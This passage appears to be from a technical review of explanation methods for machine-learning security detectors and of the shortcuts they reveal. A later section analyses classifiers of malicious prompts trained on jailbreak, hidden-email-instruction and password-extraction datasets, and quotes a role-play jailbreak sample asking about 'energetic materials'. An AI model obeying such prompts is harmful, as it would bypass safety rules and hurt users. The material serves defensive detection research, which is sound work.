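A detector needs a value for every feature, so "deleting" one means replacing its value. For File A (entropy 0.9, suspicious imports 0.5, build-tool marker on), which the small detector flags with a probability of 0.97, the replacement decides which explanation wins:

| Deleted feature | Probability if replaced with zero | Probability if replaced with the typical benign value |
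|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Suspicious imports | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Build-tool marker | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The best explanation ranks entropy first when the test replaces features with zeros, but ranks the marker first when it replaces them with benign values. Integrated gradients rank entropy first from an all-zero baseline and the marker first from a typical benign file, so each version does best on the test whose replacement values match its baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes the same effect in image classifiers. Warnecke and colleagues used zeros as the replacement in three of their four detectors, which may have favoured integrated gradients if the method's baseline was also zero.

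Setting a feature to 0 cannot test an explanation that points to something missing, such as a code signature, if the detector already stores its absence as 0, because the input does not change.

Deletion can also create an off-distribution input. No working program has an entropy of zero, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.12 shows how the detector responds to a file that can't exist. In a complex detector, such a fall might occur because the feature is important or just because the input is strange. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two attempts to separate these effects. ROAR retrains the model on data with the features removed, so that inputs with gaps are no longer off-distribution. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead, and its developers found that the pattern of the gaps can itself reveal the class.

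Neither retraining the model nor filling in realistic estimated values fully suits an audit, because retraining tests a different model from the deployed one and the estimated values may restore the deleted information. *Back to the Baseline* reports a similar trade-off for images, where the replacement values that remove information most effectively also push the image off-distribution fastest. Filling the gap with realistic image content did not solve the problem. Reversing the test, by inserting the top features into an empty input, doesn't avoid it either, because the empty input is already off-distribution. The best scores then go to methods that get the model out of that state in the fewest steps.

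A random control is easy to run. The video study compares how much the score drops when it deletes the items an explanation picks out and when it deletes the same number of randomly chosen items. An auditor can do the same with features, using at least two replacement values. If random deletions lower the score just as much, the explanation fails the test.

Different tests can still give opposite results for the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices: how the explanation is read as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. An auditor should therefore decide which claim to test before choosing a test. If the claim is that File A's entropy sets it apart from ordinary programs, the test should replace that entropy with a value typical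 of ordinary programs, not with zero.

### The benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues

When Warnecke and colleagues began their comparison, they knew of only one explanation method that anyone had examined in computer security. They rebuilt four published systems:

- Drebin+, which detects Android malware from permissions, function calls, network addresses and similar features;
- Mimicus+, the PDF classifier with 135 yes-or-no features;
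- DAMD, which reads the raw instructions of Android apps, more than 500,000 of them in the largest;
- VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code.

Three of the six explanation methods need white-box access: plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that every layer has the same total.

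The other three methods need only query access to the detector. LIME makes many copies of the input with random features set to zero, runs the detector on them and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The version of SHAP in this study works the same way but weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear formulas.

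Besides descriptive accuracy, the researchers used five criteria. Sparsity measures how many attributions are close to zero, which matters because an analyst can read only a short list. For one piece of Android malware, LRP gave 14 instructions an attribution above 0.2 on a scale up to 1, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions an attribution that high. Stability is the share of top features that two runs on the same input have in common. Efficiency is the time per explanation. Completeness means that a method returns a usable explanation for every possible input. It is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients. Robustness is resistance to attackers who try to separate the explanation from the decision. The researchers judged robustness from earlier work, ran no attacks themselves, and considered all six methods vulnerable.

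The table's four middle columns give the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The overlap column gives the range across the four systems, based on the top 50 features for DAMD and the top 10 for the other three.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Overlap between runs | Time per Drebin+ app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.0 | 0.008 s |
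| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.0 | 0.11 s |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.008 s |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.04–0.48 | 0.03 s |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.02–0.42 | 4.6 s |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.01–0.44 | 9.1 s |

Plain gradients almost match integrated gradients on the first two systems, but do far worse on raw instructions and source code. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods rank higher on every criterion. LIME is a partial exception. It narrowly has the best deletion score on VulDeePecker, and its average deletion score over the four systems (0.582) is slightly better than that of plain gradients (0.600). It also takes 0.21 seconds per explanation on average, against 0.30 for integrated gradients. But the query-based methods slow down as inputs grow. LEMNA took more than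 11 minutes per app on DAMD, and about an hour for the largest one.

These methods sometimes return nothing useful. In Drebin+, a few features make an app look malicious and a great many make it look benign. Setting random features of a benign app to zero rarely makes the detector flag it, so nearly all the altered copies get the same label and the linear formula has nothing to fit. For one benign app, SHAP assigned every feature an attribution of zero.

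The researchers found that an explanation could be usable if at least 5% of the altered copies changed class. The paper gives varying figures, from 24% to 33%, for the share of benign Drebin+ apps that met this condition. In DAMD, the share was at most 6%. Among malicious apps, it was about 97% in Drebin+ and 95% in DAMD. The low shares for benign apps therefore hardly affect a team that only wants its correct alerts explained. They matter much more to an auditor who asks why a detector let a file through, as an auditor naturally would after a missed attack.

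For an auditor without white-box access, Warnecke and colleagues recommend either using LIME or querying the detector many times, training a neural network to imitate it and explaining the imitation. On Drebin+, the imitations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original detector, and on Mimicus+ about 55%. The Drebin+ imitations shared about 85% with one another, so two imitations may give the same explanation and both be wrong about the original.

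### Repeatable and wrong

An explanation can be stable without identifying the features a detector relies on. Listing the features in alphabetical order every time, for example, would score a perfect 1.0 for stability. In the benchmark's tests on VulDeePecker, plain gradients gave the same answer every time, while LIME changed more than half of its top ten features between runs. But deleting LIME's top features lowered the detector's score much faster than deleting those chosen by gradients.

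Low overlap is still a serious defect, because an auditor who runs the method once may report features that a second run would not select. Part of the instability comes from using too few queries. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 altered copies per input for LIME and LEMNA, but Drebin+ has thousands of features and DAMD can have hundreds of thousands. 500 data points can't determine a linear formula with that many unknowns. More queries should help, but they take longer to run. SHAP isn't inherently unstable, since its exact calculation for decision trees involves no random sampling.

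LIME and SHAP explanations vary less between runs when inputs have fewer features, but they still vary. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, ran the same methods on five security datasets with between 38 and 135 features. The overlap between the top ten features of two runs ranged from 0.12 to 0.56 for LIME and from 0.17 to 0.77 for SHAP. Integrated gradients and plain gradients again had an overlap of 1.0.

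Some studies use "stability" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation survives a small change to the input. Nti (2026) tested this in *EGAMA-RC*, a system that sorts malware alerts from computer memory, by making small adversarial changes to the inputs of a neural network. On average, 95% of the top five features stayed the same, but the rank correlation over the features was only 0.72, and 12.5% of the predictions changed. An explanation that stays the same when the prediction changes is not obviously good, so an auditor should report those cases separately. Nti treats attribution stability as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of what caused a prediction.

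*UNAD+* (2026), which presents a system for detecting unknown network attacks, offers weaker evidence. It concludes that LIME is suitable for analysts because LIME's explanations "appeared broadly consistent" in the representative cases the researchers inspected. LIME has done badly when others measured the overlap, so an auditor shouldn't accept this conclusion without a numerical measure of consistency.

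### How SHAP fills in missing features

SHAP asks how the detector's expected output changes as it learns the input's features one by one. For a detector with d features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is a weight, which makes φᵢ the average change in output when feature i is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the features. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

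A detector can't run on an incomplete input, so SHAP software has to fill in the missing features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines two ways of doing this. Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from other files at random, regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP takes them from files that match the known features.

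Suppose again that half of the data are copies of File A and half are copies of the typical benign file. File A's raw score is 3.4 and the average is 0.6, so there are 2.8 points to divide:

| Version of SHAP | Entropy | Suspicious imports | Build-tool marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Conditional | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.8 |

The interventional figures reflect the detector's weights, because each is the weight times the difference between File A's value and the average. But to compute them, the software has to score files that combine File A's entropy with the benign file's marker, and no such files occur in the data.

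Conditional SHAP scores only combinations of feature values that occur in the data. In this dataset, any one feature is enough to identify which of the two files it came from, so whichever feature is revealed first gets all 2.8 points. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders and therefore receives a third of the points. A detector that used only the marker, but gave the two files the same scores as this one does, would get exactly the same explanation.

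Mohseni and colleagues proved that when a detector's feature groups depend on one another, interventional SHAP queries the detector on inputs whose distribution differs from that of real files. They then measured this dependence in three malware datasets. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, strings and byte entropy of a file were correlated. In EMBER-2024, the headers, imports, code-signing data and directory entries were most informative in combination. They concluded that interventional SHAP creates combinations of feature groups that no real program would have.

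The proof shows only that the mixed files are unrepresentative as a set. Any particular one might exist, or an attacker might be able to build it. The measurements also don't show how much the mixed files distort the attributions. They cause no distortion with a linear score like the small detector's, but a flexible model might behave arbitrarily on them, as the random forests did when Hooker and Mentch shuffled correlated features.

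### Credit for features the detector ignores

Conditional SHAP has a different weakness, which Mohseni and colleagues work out exactly. Suppose that a detector uses only feature R₁, and that R₂ is a perfect copy which it ignores. Let g be the output for the file in question and μ the average output. If neither feature is known, the expected output is μ. If either is known, so is the other, and the expected output is g. Therefore

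v(∅) = μ and v({R₁}) = v({R₂}) = v({R₁, R₂}) = g

With two features there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

φ(R₁) = ½ [v({R₁}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({R₁, R₂}) − v({R₂})]
= ½ (g − μ) + ½ (g − g)
= ½ (g − μ)

Swapping R₁ and R₂ in the calculation gives the copy the same attribution, so R₁ loses half its credit to a feature the detector doesn't use. With m identical features, each gets 1/m of the credit, because only the first to be revealed changes the expected output. Someone could therefore cut a shortcut's attribution to a hundredth, without changing any decision, by adding 99 copies of it to the feature list. Under interventional SHAP, R₁ keeps all the credit and R₂ gets zero, because changing R₂ never changes the output.

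An explanation can give credit to a feature the detector doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does. Suppose a detector outputs 1 (an alert) for files with high entropy and 0 otherwise, and half of all files have high entropy. The detector doesn't use the compiler as an input, but 80% of the files from one compiler have high entropy. For a high-entropy file from that compiler, conditional SHAP with these two features gives the compiler an attribution of ½ (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, as if it counted towards an alert. In another dataset, where half of all files still have high entropy but only 20% of that compiler's files do, the attribution for the same file and detector would be −0.15, as if the compiler counted against an alert.

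Mohseni and colleagues tested whether copying features dilutes their attribution, using a tree-based LightGBM detector on EMBER-2018. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5% against a predicted 50%, and the copies received 2.262. As they added more copies, up to 100, the average loss stayed at about 45% instead of approaching 100%. XGBoost detectors gave erratic results, with an average loss of 38% and a median of 29%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, and others gained some.

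These figures support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but explains the results by how the two programs choose between identical columns when they build trees. That implies the researchers built new trees after adding the copies. If so, the new trees may have used the copies in place of some originals, and SHAP would have credited them correctly. This would also explain why the loss levelled off, since trees that already have two identical columns gain nothing from a third. The experiment shows convincingly that adding redundant columns can halve a feature's reported importance while accuracy stays the same. It doesn't isolate the flaw in conditional SHAP, and the proof is better evidence for that. The reversal of sign rests on proof alone, because the researchers did not measure it.

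The paper's conclusion that SHAP is a limited diagnostic and needs an explicitly stated data distribution still holds. Interventional SHAP is better for supporting a claim that a decision depended on a feature, because it assigns zero to any feature the detector doesn't use. Conditional SHAP measures what a feature indicates about the detector's likely output, which depends on the data as well as the model. A SHAP chart can't support either kind of claim unless it is labelled with the version used.

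### When methods disagree

Bhusal and colleagues trained a PDF malware classifier with an accuracy of 99.6% and used eight explanation methods to list its ten most relevant features. Seven different features ranked first across the eight lists. Integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, produced identical lists, but the list from plain gradients shared only one feature with them. The LIME list had no features in common with the list from occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. The number of JavaScript elements, a well-known warning sign in PDF files, appeared in only two of the eight lists.

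The methods also differed on whether the same input counted for or against a classification. Bhusal and colleagues examined a sequence of ten log entries that a neural network had classified as abnormal. Plain gradients and two other methods ranked the first entry, a routine message about receiving data, as the strongest reason for the alert. Other methods scored that entry as evidence against the alert.

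Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate. They answer different questions, so several rankings can be correct at once, as they were for File A. The rest is error, caused by too few queries or by inputs on which the detector behaves arbitrarily. An auditor can separate the two to some extent by giving all the methods the same baseline and running the randomized ones several times. If a method's rankings vary between runs as much as they differ from those of other methods, the disagreement is little evidence about the detector. The best way to settle a specific dispute, such as whether the first log entry raised the score, is to change the entry to a stated alternative and run the detector again.

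How sensible an answer looks is a poor basis for choosing an explanation method. A malware specialist whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed would keep only the methods that ranked the average position of images as the most important feature. This selects for agreement with the specialist's expectations, so if the classifier had learned something else, the specialist would discard the explanations that revealed it.

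Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are accurate. Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026) compare SHAP with LIME on *eDySec*, a detector of malicious Python packages. They conclude that both methods point to a consistent set of behaviours, and that this strengthens confidence that the detector relies on meaningful evidence. In their benign examples, however, SHAP counts process activity and input/output activity as evidence that the package is benign, while LIME counts both as evidence against that. They don't say whether the two examples show the same package. If they do, the methods contradict each other on two of the main features; otherwise, the comparison can't establish that the methods agree. Even full agreement would leave doubt, because both methods query the detector on altered inputs and could share the resulting errors.

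### Detectors that explain themselves

One reply to all this is to stop explaining opaque models and build detectors whose decisions come with their own explanations. Shreekumar and colleagues' detector, XSEC, is a recent attempt. It learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns, and a mask for each prototype that selects a few features. Given a new input, it keeps the features in a mask, passes them through a neural network and measures how similar the result is to the prototype. The similarity scores alone determine the decision. For the explanation, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the chosen class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity:

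w = Σⱼ sⱼ · mⱼ

where sⱼ is the similarity to prototype j and mⱼ is its mask, a list of zeros and ones. If one mask selects entropy and imports with a similarity of 4, and another selects entropy and the build-tool marker with a similarity of 3, entropy gets 7, imports 4 and the marker 3.

With this design, an auditor could rule out reliance on a feature, which post-hoc methods rarely allow. A feature that no mask selects cannot affect any decision. The auditor would have to check that the feature's value is exactly 0 in every mask, because training only pushes mask values towards 0 and 1. XSEC is still only partly transparent. Its explanation gives every feature in a mask the same weight, even if the neural network behind the mask hardly responds to some of them. It also gives no direction of effect and leaves out the prototypes of the other classes, which influence the decision as well.

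It is also somewhat less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same data:

| Task | XSEC accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | XSEC false-positive rate | Ordinary network false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.45% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
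| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.53% | 1.32% | 0.89% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

In the phishing test set, XSEC flagged about 71 of roughly 1,000 legitimate websites and the ordinary network flagged about 31, so Shreekumar and colleagues seem too generous in calling this a minimal compromise. The PDF figures come from about seven false alarms against none, which is too few for a precise comparison.

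XSEC's explanations did well in three tests of faithfulness, outperforming LIME, SHAP and plain gradients throughout. When the researchers kept the top features and randomised the rest, XSEC preserved the original decision best on three of the five datasets. When they moved the top features into an input from another class, XSEC did best on network intrusion and was competitive on the other datasets. When they randomised the top features instead, occlusion did best, which is unsurprising because that test closely resembles how occlusion works.

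XSEC's other advantages are mostly over the query-based methods. It scored 1.0 for stability, but so did every gradient method. It explained the PDF test set in 3.4 seconds, while LIME took 194 seconds and SHAP took 402. The gradient methods were much closer, with integrated gradients taking 11 seconds and plain gradients 0.7. SHAP's explanations were sparser than XSEC's on all five datasets. An operator who already has white-box access to a more accurate network would therefore gain less from switching to XSEC than the comparison with SHAP suggests.

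The design also leaves a tension between accuracy and explanation. XSEC did no better than chance on PDF files with three prototypes per class. Increasing the number to 30 raised its accuracy to 99.8%, close to the ordinary network's, but made the explanations slightly less faithful. The loss of faithfulness was severe on the two network datasets.

A detector with built-in explanations can still learn the wrong thing. In the network intrusion data, most benign flows have a minimum time-to-live value of 31, and malicious ones usually have a higher value. The value depends on a packet's route and the sending machine's settings, and Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is specific to this dataset. XSEC ranked the value among its top three features for one benign and one malicious flow. LIME and SHAP, applied to a different neural network, ranked it between 8th and 31st. The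 researchers present XSEC's ranking as an advantage because the feature separates the two classes, but the other network may have relied on it less. XSEC also flagged a harmless flow with a value of 254, and its explanation again listed time-to-live among the main reasons.

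## Can explanations reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing?

The high rank of time-to-live in XSEC's explanations suggests that the detector learned a shortcut. Explanations have helped researchers find many shortcuts in security classifiers. These cases also show that an auditor could easily find one shortcut and miss the rest, or suspect a harmless feature.

### How shortcuts enter security data

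Researchers rarely get their malicious and benign samples from the same place. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* illustrates this with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps in a random sample come from Google Play, but among apps that at least ten antivirus products detect, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. A classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by recognising which market an app came from.

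The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other, then trained and tested a linear classifier on each. It detected 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware on Google Play has already passed the store's own checks and may be harder to detect, which could explain some of the drop.

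Laboratory networks cause a similar problem, because the few machines that carry out the attacks may differ from the rest in operating system as well as address. Collection dates can also cause it. If the malware in a dataset is several years older than the benign software, any feature that changes over time, such as the compiler version, will separate the two classes.

Ordinary test scores miss all of this because the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data. The address play.google.com is as useful on the test apps as on the training apps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that when a model relies on a shortcut, average accuracy overestimates how well it generalises, and performance can drop sharply once the shortcut changes or disappears.

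*Dos and Don'ts* also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences. The reviewers found spurious correlations in 20% of them, and sometimes could not tell whether there were any because a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions. They add that a shortcut in one setting can be a valid signal in another, so an auditor needs a statement of what the classifier is supposed to detect before calling a feature a shortcut.

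### Suspicious features in three detectors

Besides scoring explanation methods, Warnecke and colleagues read the explanations as a security analyst would. In the PDF malware detector, they compared the top features from integrated gradients with how often each feature is present in the two classes. Four of these features show how differently a high rank can be justified:

| Feature | Counts towards | Present in benign files | Present in malicious files |
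|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript elements | malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Fonts | benign | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| Trailer sections | malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% |
| Average page position | malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% |

JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but the researchers point out that an attacker could avoid or disguise it. They consider the number of trailer sections and the number of US letter-size pages to be artefacts of the dataset. Paper size probably reflects where a document was made.

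The high ranking of the average page position is probably misleading. This yes-or-no feature is present in practically every file, so it cannot separate the classes or serve as a shortcut in this dataset. It may rank highly because integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline can attribute the effect of a constant in the detector's formula to a feature that always equals 1. An auditor can detect this by checking how often each highly ranked feature occurs in each class.

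The explanations highlighted sensible features for the Android detector's alerts but poor ones for its benign verdicts. For malware, these were the permission to send text messages and access to the phone's identity, which fit malware that secretly texts premium-rate numbers. For benign apps, they were touchscreen support, an entry in the app launcher and internet access, all of which are common in both classes. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that these three features together form an artefact. An auditor who examined only correct alerts would have missed it.

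For the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker, the explanations highlighted semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which occur in all kinds of source code. *Dos and Don'ts* followed this up by listing the ten most important tokens in every training example. An opening bracket appeared in 61% of the lists and INT1, a placeholder for a number, in 71%. The paper also found that some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe code. It concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts.

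The buffer sizes are a flaw in the dataset but weak evidence about this detector. VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of 32 from one of 100. A comparison with a simpler model gives stronger evidence. A linear classifier that used only runs of three tokens found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker found 81.8%. A model can therefore do well on this dataset by recognising token combinations, without modelling much of what the code does. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that VulDeePecker also learned to recognise token combinations.

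For all three detectors, the explanations identified features that the classifier may have wrongly relied on. To confirm this, an auditor can change the suspicious feature and rerun the classifier, retrain without the feature, or test on data in which it no longer predicts the label. The last check matters most, as the history of one intrusion dataset shows.

### The time-to-live shortcut

Time-to-live (TTL) is a counter in every internet packet. The sender's operating system sets it to a fixed number, commonly 64 on Linux and Mac computers and 128 on Windows, and each router along the way lowers it by one. Its value on arrival therefore depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers the packet passed through.

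Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, came across the problem while looking for the smallest useful set of features in UNSW-NB15, a popular dataset recorded on a test network. They ranked the features by three statistical measures, added them to a classifier one at a time, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign flow. AUC reached its maximum with the first feature, which was based on time to live (TTL) in all three rankings. A random forest had a higher AUC with any one of the three TTL features than with all 38 features, and a neural network with any one of them came close to its AUC with all 38.

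The researchers can think of no plausible reason why TTL would predict attacks so well on a real network. They attribute the result to the design of the test network, such as where the attacking and victim machines were placed, and compare TTL to a "hidden label". They recommend removing all three TTL features. The neural network's AUC was still 0.989 without them. The other 35 features may describe attacks well, or they may also reveal which machine sent the traffic.

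To tell these apart, someone had to test on another network. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, did so. They trained XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, on a version of UNSW-NB15 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset from a different institution with the same feature definitions. Both samples were half attacks and half benign traffic. To find suspects, they trained a tree with a single split on each feature separately and examined any feature that reached an F1 score above 0.90 alone. They then removed the suspects in three stages:

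| Features removed | Features left | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on the other dataset | Attacks missed in the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| TTL, packet lengths and three TCP features | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

An auditor who had read the 2021 paper might have asked for TTL to be removed, seen an F1 score of 0.997 and approved a classifier that misses 97% of attacks on another network. The score on the original dataset was practically the same at every stage, so the auditor could not have used it to tell which features were harmful.

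A likely reason is that several features carry the same information. The TCP features in the last group include window sizes, which, like TTL, depend partly on the sender's operating system. A classifier retrained without TTL can therefore still identify the machine from the remaining features. Atif and Ali also conclude that the problem is spread across the features. Their hypothesis, which they say is untested, is that the second stage made things worse because packet lengths contain some real information about attacks as well as traces of the equipment.

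The experiment does not show exactly which features were at fault. Atif and Ali never removed the three TCP features alone, so removing the TTL and packet-length features may have been unnecessary. They also used the score on the second dataset to choose the final set of features, so 0.8116 is an optimistic estimate. A classifier that flagged every flow would score 0.667 on such balanced data. This one wrongly flagged 27% of the benign flows. When they swapped the datasets and trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the F1 score with the same 29 features was only 0.073.

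The two datasets also contain almost entirely different kinds of attack, so some loss of performance is expected. But unfamiliar attacks cannot fully explain the results in the first two rows of the table, because the third classifier detected most of the same attacks with less information. Something in the features removed for the third classifier had misled the first two.

### What a drop on new data can mean

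Testing on a separately collected dataset is a good way to confirm a suspected shortcut, provided both tests use the same features. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on UNSW-NB15 and another intrusion dataset, TON_IoT. Accuracy was 95% and 99.8% when the models were tested on the dataset they were trained on, but below 40% when they were tested on the other one. However, the cross-dataset tests used only the seven features that the datasets share, and the original tests used all the available features. The drop therefore combines the effects of changing the network and losing features.

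A single score can also make a useless classifier look good. In one of the swapped tests, logistic regression had an accuracy of 77.8% and detected 99.8% of the attacks. These figures and its precision imply that about 78% of the test flows were attacks and that the model flagged nearly every flow.

Explanations may help show why a classifier fails on new data, even when the features look sensible. Islam and Khan (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, trained classifiers on the permissions that apps request. On the larger of two datasets, the classifiers were about 97% accurate, but on the other they were 69–73% accurate and caught only 52–60% of the malware. SHAP ranked the permission to read the phone's state first for random forests trained on either dataset. Having this permission mostly counted towards malware in one forest,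 but in the other it counted for or against malware depending on the app's other permissions.

Warnecke and colleagues considered this same permission a sensible sign of malware, but what it indicated about an app depended on where the apps came from. An auditor who only checked whether the top features were relevant to security would have accepted both classifiers. Islam and Khan describe the SHAP differences as evidence of the failure, but they do not show that this permission caused it. They also found that 59% of the missed malware apps were closer to a benign training example than to a malicious one, compared with 6% of the detected malware apps.

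### Shortcuts in malicious-prompt classifiers

Fomin looks for the same problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how well existing detectors work. The study combines 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to make a model break its safety rules, instructions hidden in emails and attempts to extract a password, as well as ordinary questions and business emails.

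The classifier is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it reads the end of a prompt. The AUC of 0.996 mentioned earlier came from ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test data. Fomin obtained the 0.912 by holding out one dataset at a time, training on the others, testing on the held-out one and pooling the results. The gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points with three other language models.

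After Fomin merged two similar collections, 11 of the 17 datasets contained only one class (six malicious, five benign), so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can use that to predict the label. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, against 5.6% for guessing. The problem also appeared in a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, where accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set when the rest of the dataset was in training and 69.1% when all of it was held out, although the two figures come from different samples.

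Fomin trained a second version of the classifier on the output of a sparse autoencoder to find out what the original had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only a few dozen are active at once. Researchers can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The second version performed worse on held-out datasets, with an AUC of 0.838, so findings about its features may not apply to the original classifier.

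Fomin trained this version with all the datasets and then again without each dataset in turn. If feature j has the coefficient wⱼ in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is missing, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

For example, if a coefficient of 2.0 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts with Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) with another language model, Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the share is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

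Low retention is a good reason to investigate a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. The largest source of low-retention features was Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. Every prompt in it includes the same instructions to the model, and a feature that recognised those instructions would be a shortcut. But the coefficient of a legitimate feature, such as one that recognised requests for secret passwords, could also fall without Mosscap, because the remaining training data would contain few examples of such attacks. An auditor would have to read the prompts that activate the feature to tell the difference.

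Removing the 14 suspected shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

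### Explanations weighted by stability

Fomin explains a single verdict by multiplying each feature's activation zⱼ by its coefficient wⱼ. This is the same as gradient times input, because the probe's raw score is Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ + b, whose derivative with respect to zⱼ is wⱼ.

In the study's example, a prompt asks a chatbot to play an AI from a parallel universe and explain how to make "energetic materials". The classifier scores it 0.896, and the largest contributions come from features described as toxic roleplay (15.9) and harmful AI responses (13.4). Fomin concludes that the classifier correctly identifies several signs of an attack. But the third-largest contribution comes from a feature for non-English or encoded text (10.8), and the top ten also include features for garbled characters, multilingual text and inappropriate content involving minors. The prompt is in plain English and doesn't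 mention minors. Either the feature descriptions are wrong or the classifier reached the right result partly for the wrong reasons.

The list also leaves out most of the calculation. Its ten contributions add to about 60, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2. The remaining features and the constant b must therefore contribute about −57. A reader who sees only the top ten would think the evidence for the verdict was overwhelming, when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out.

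Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, which gives zⱼwⱼrⱼ, so that unstable features move down the list. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. Fomin takes this as confirmation that the method filters out artefacts, but multiplying by retention favours high-retention features whether or not they explain the verdict better. Fomin leaves human evaluation to future work.

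The weighting could mislead an audit by making the classifier look sounder than it is. If the build-tool marker in the three-feature detector had a retention of 0.1, its reported contribution to File A's score would fall from 3.0 to 0.3, but the detector would still add the full 3 points and still flag harmless programs made with that tool. An auditor should use the unweighted list to explain the decision, then compare it with the weighted list and investigate the features that drop furthest.

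### Can people find a shortcut they were not told about?

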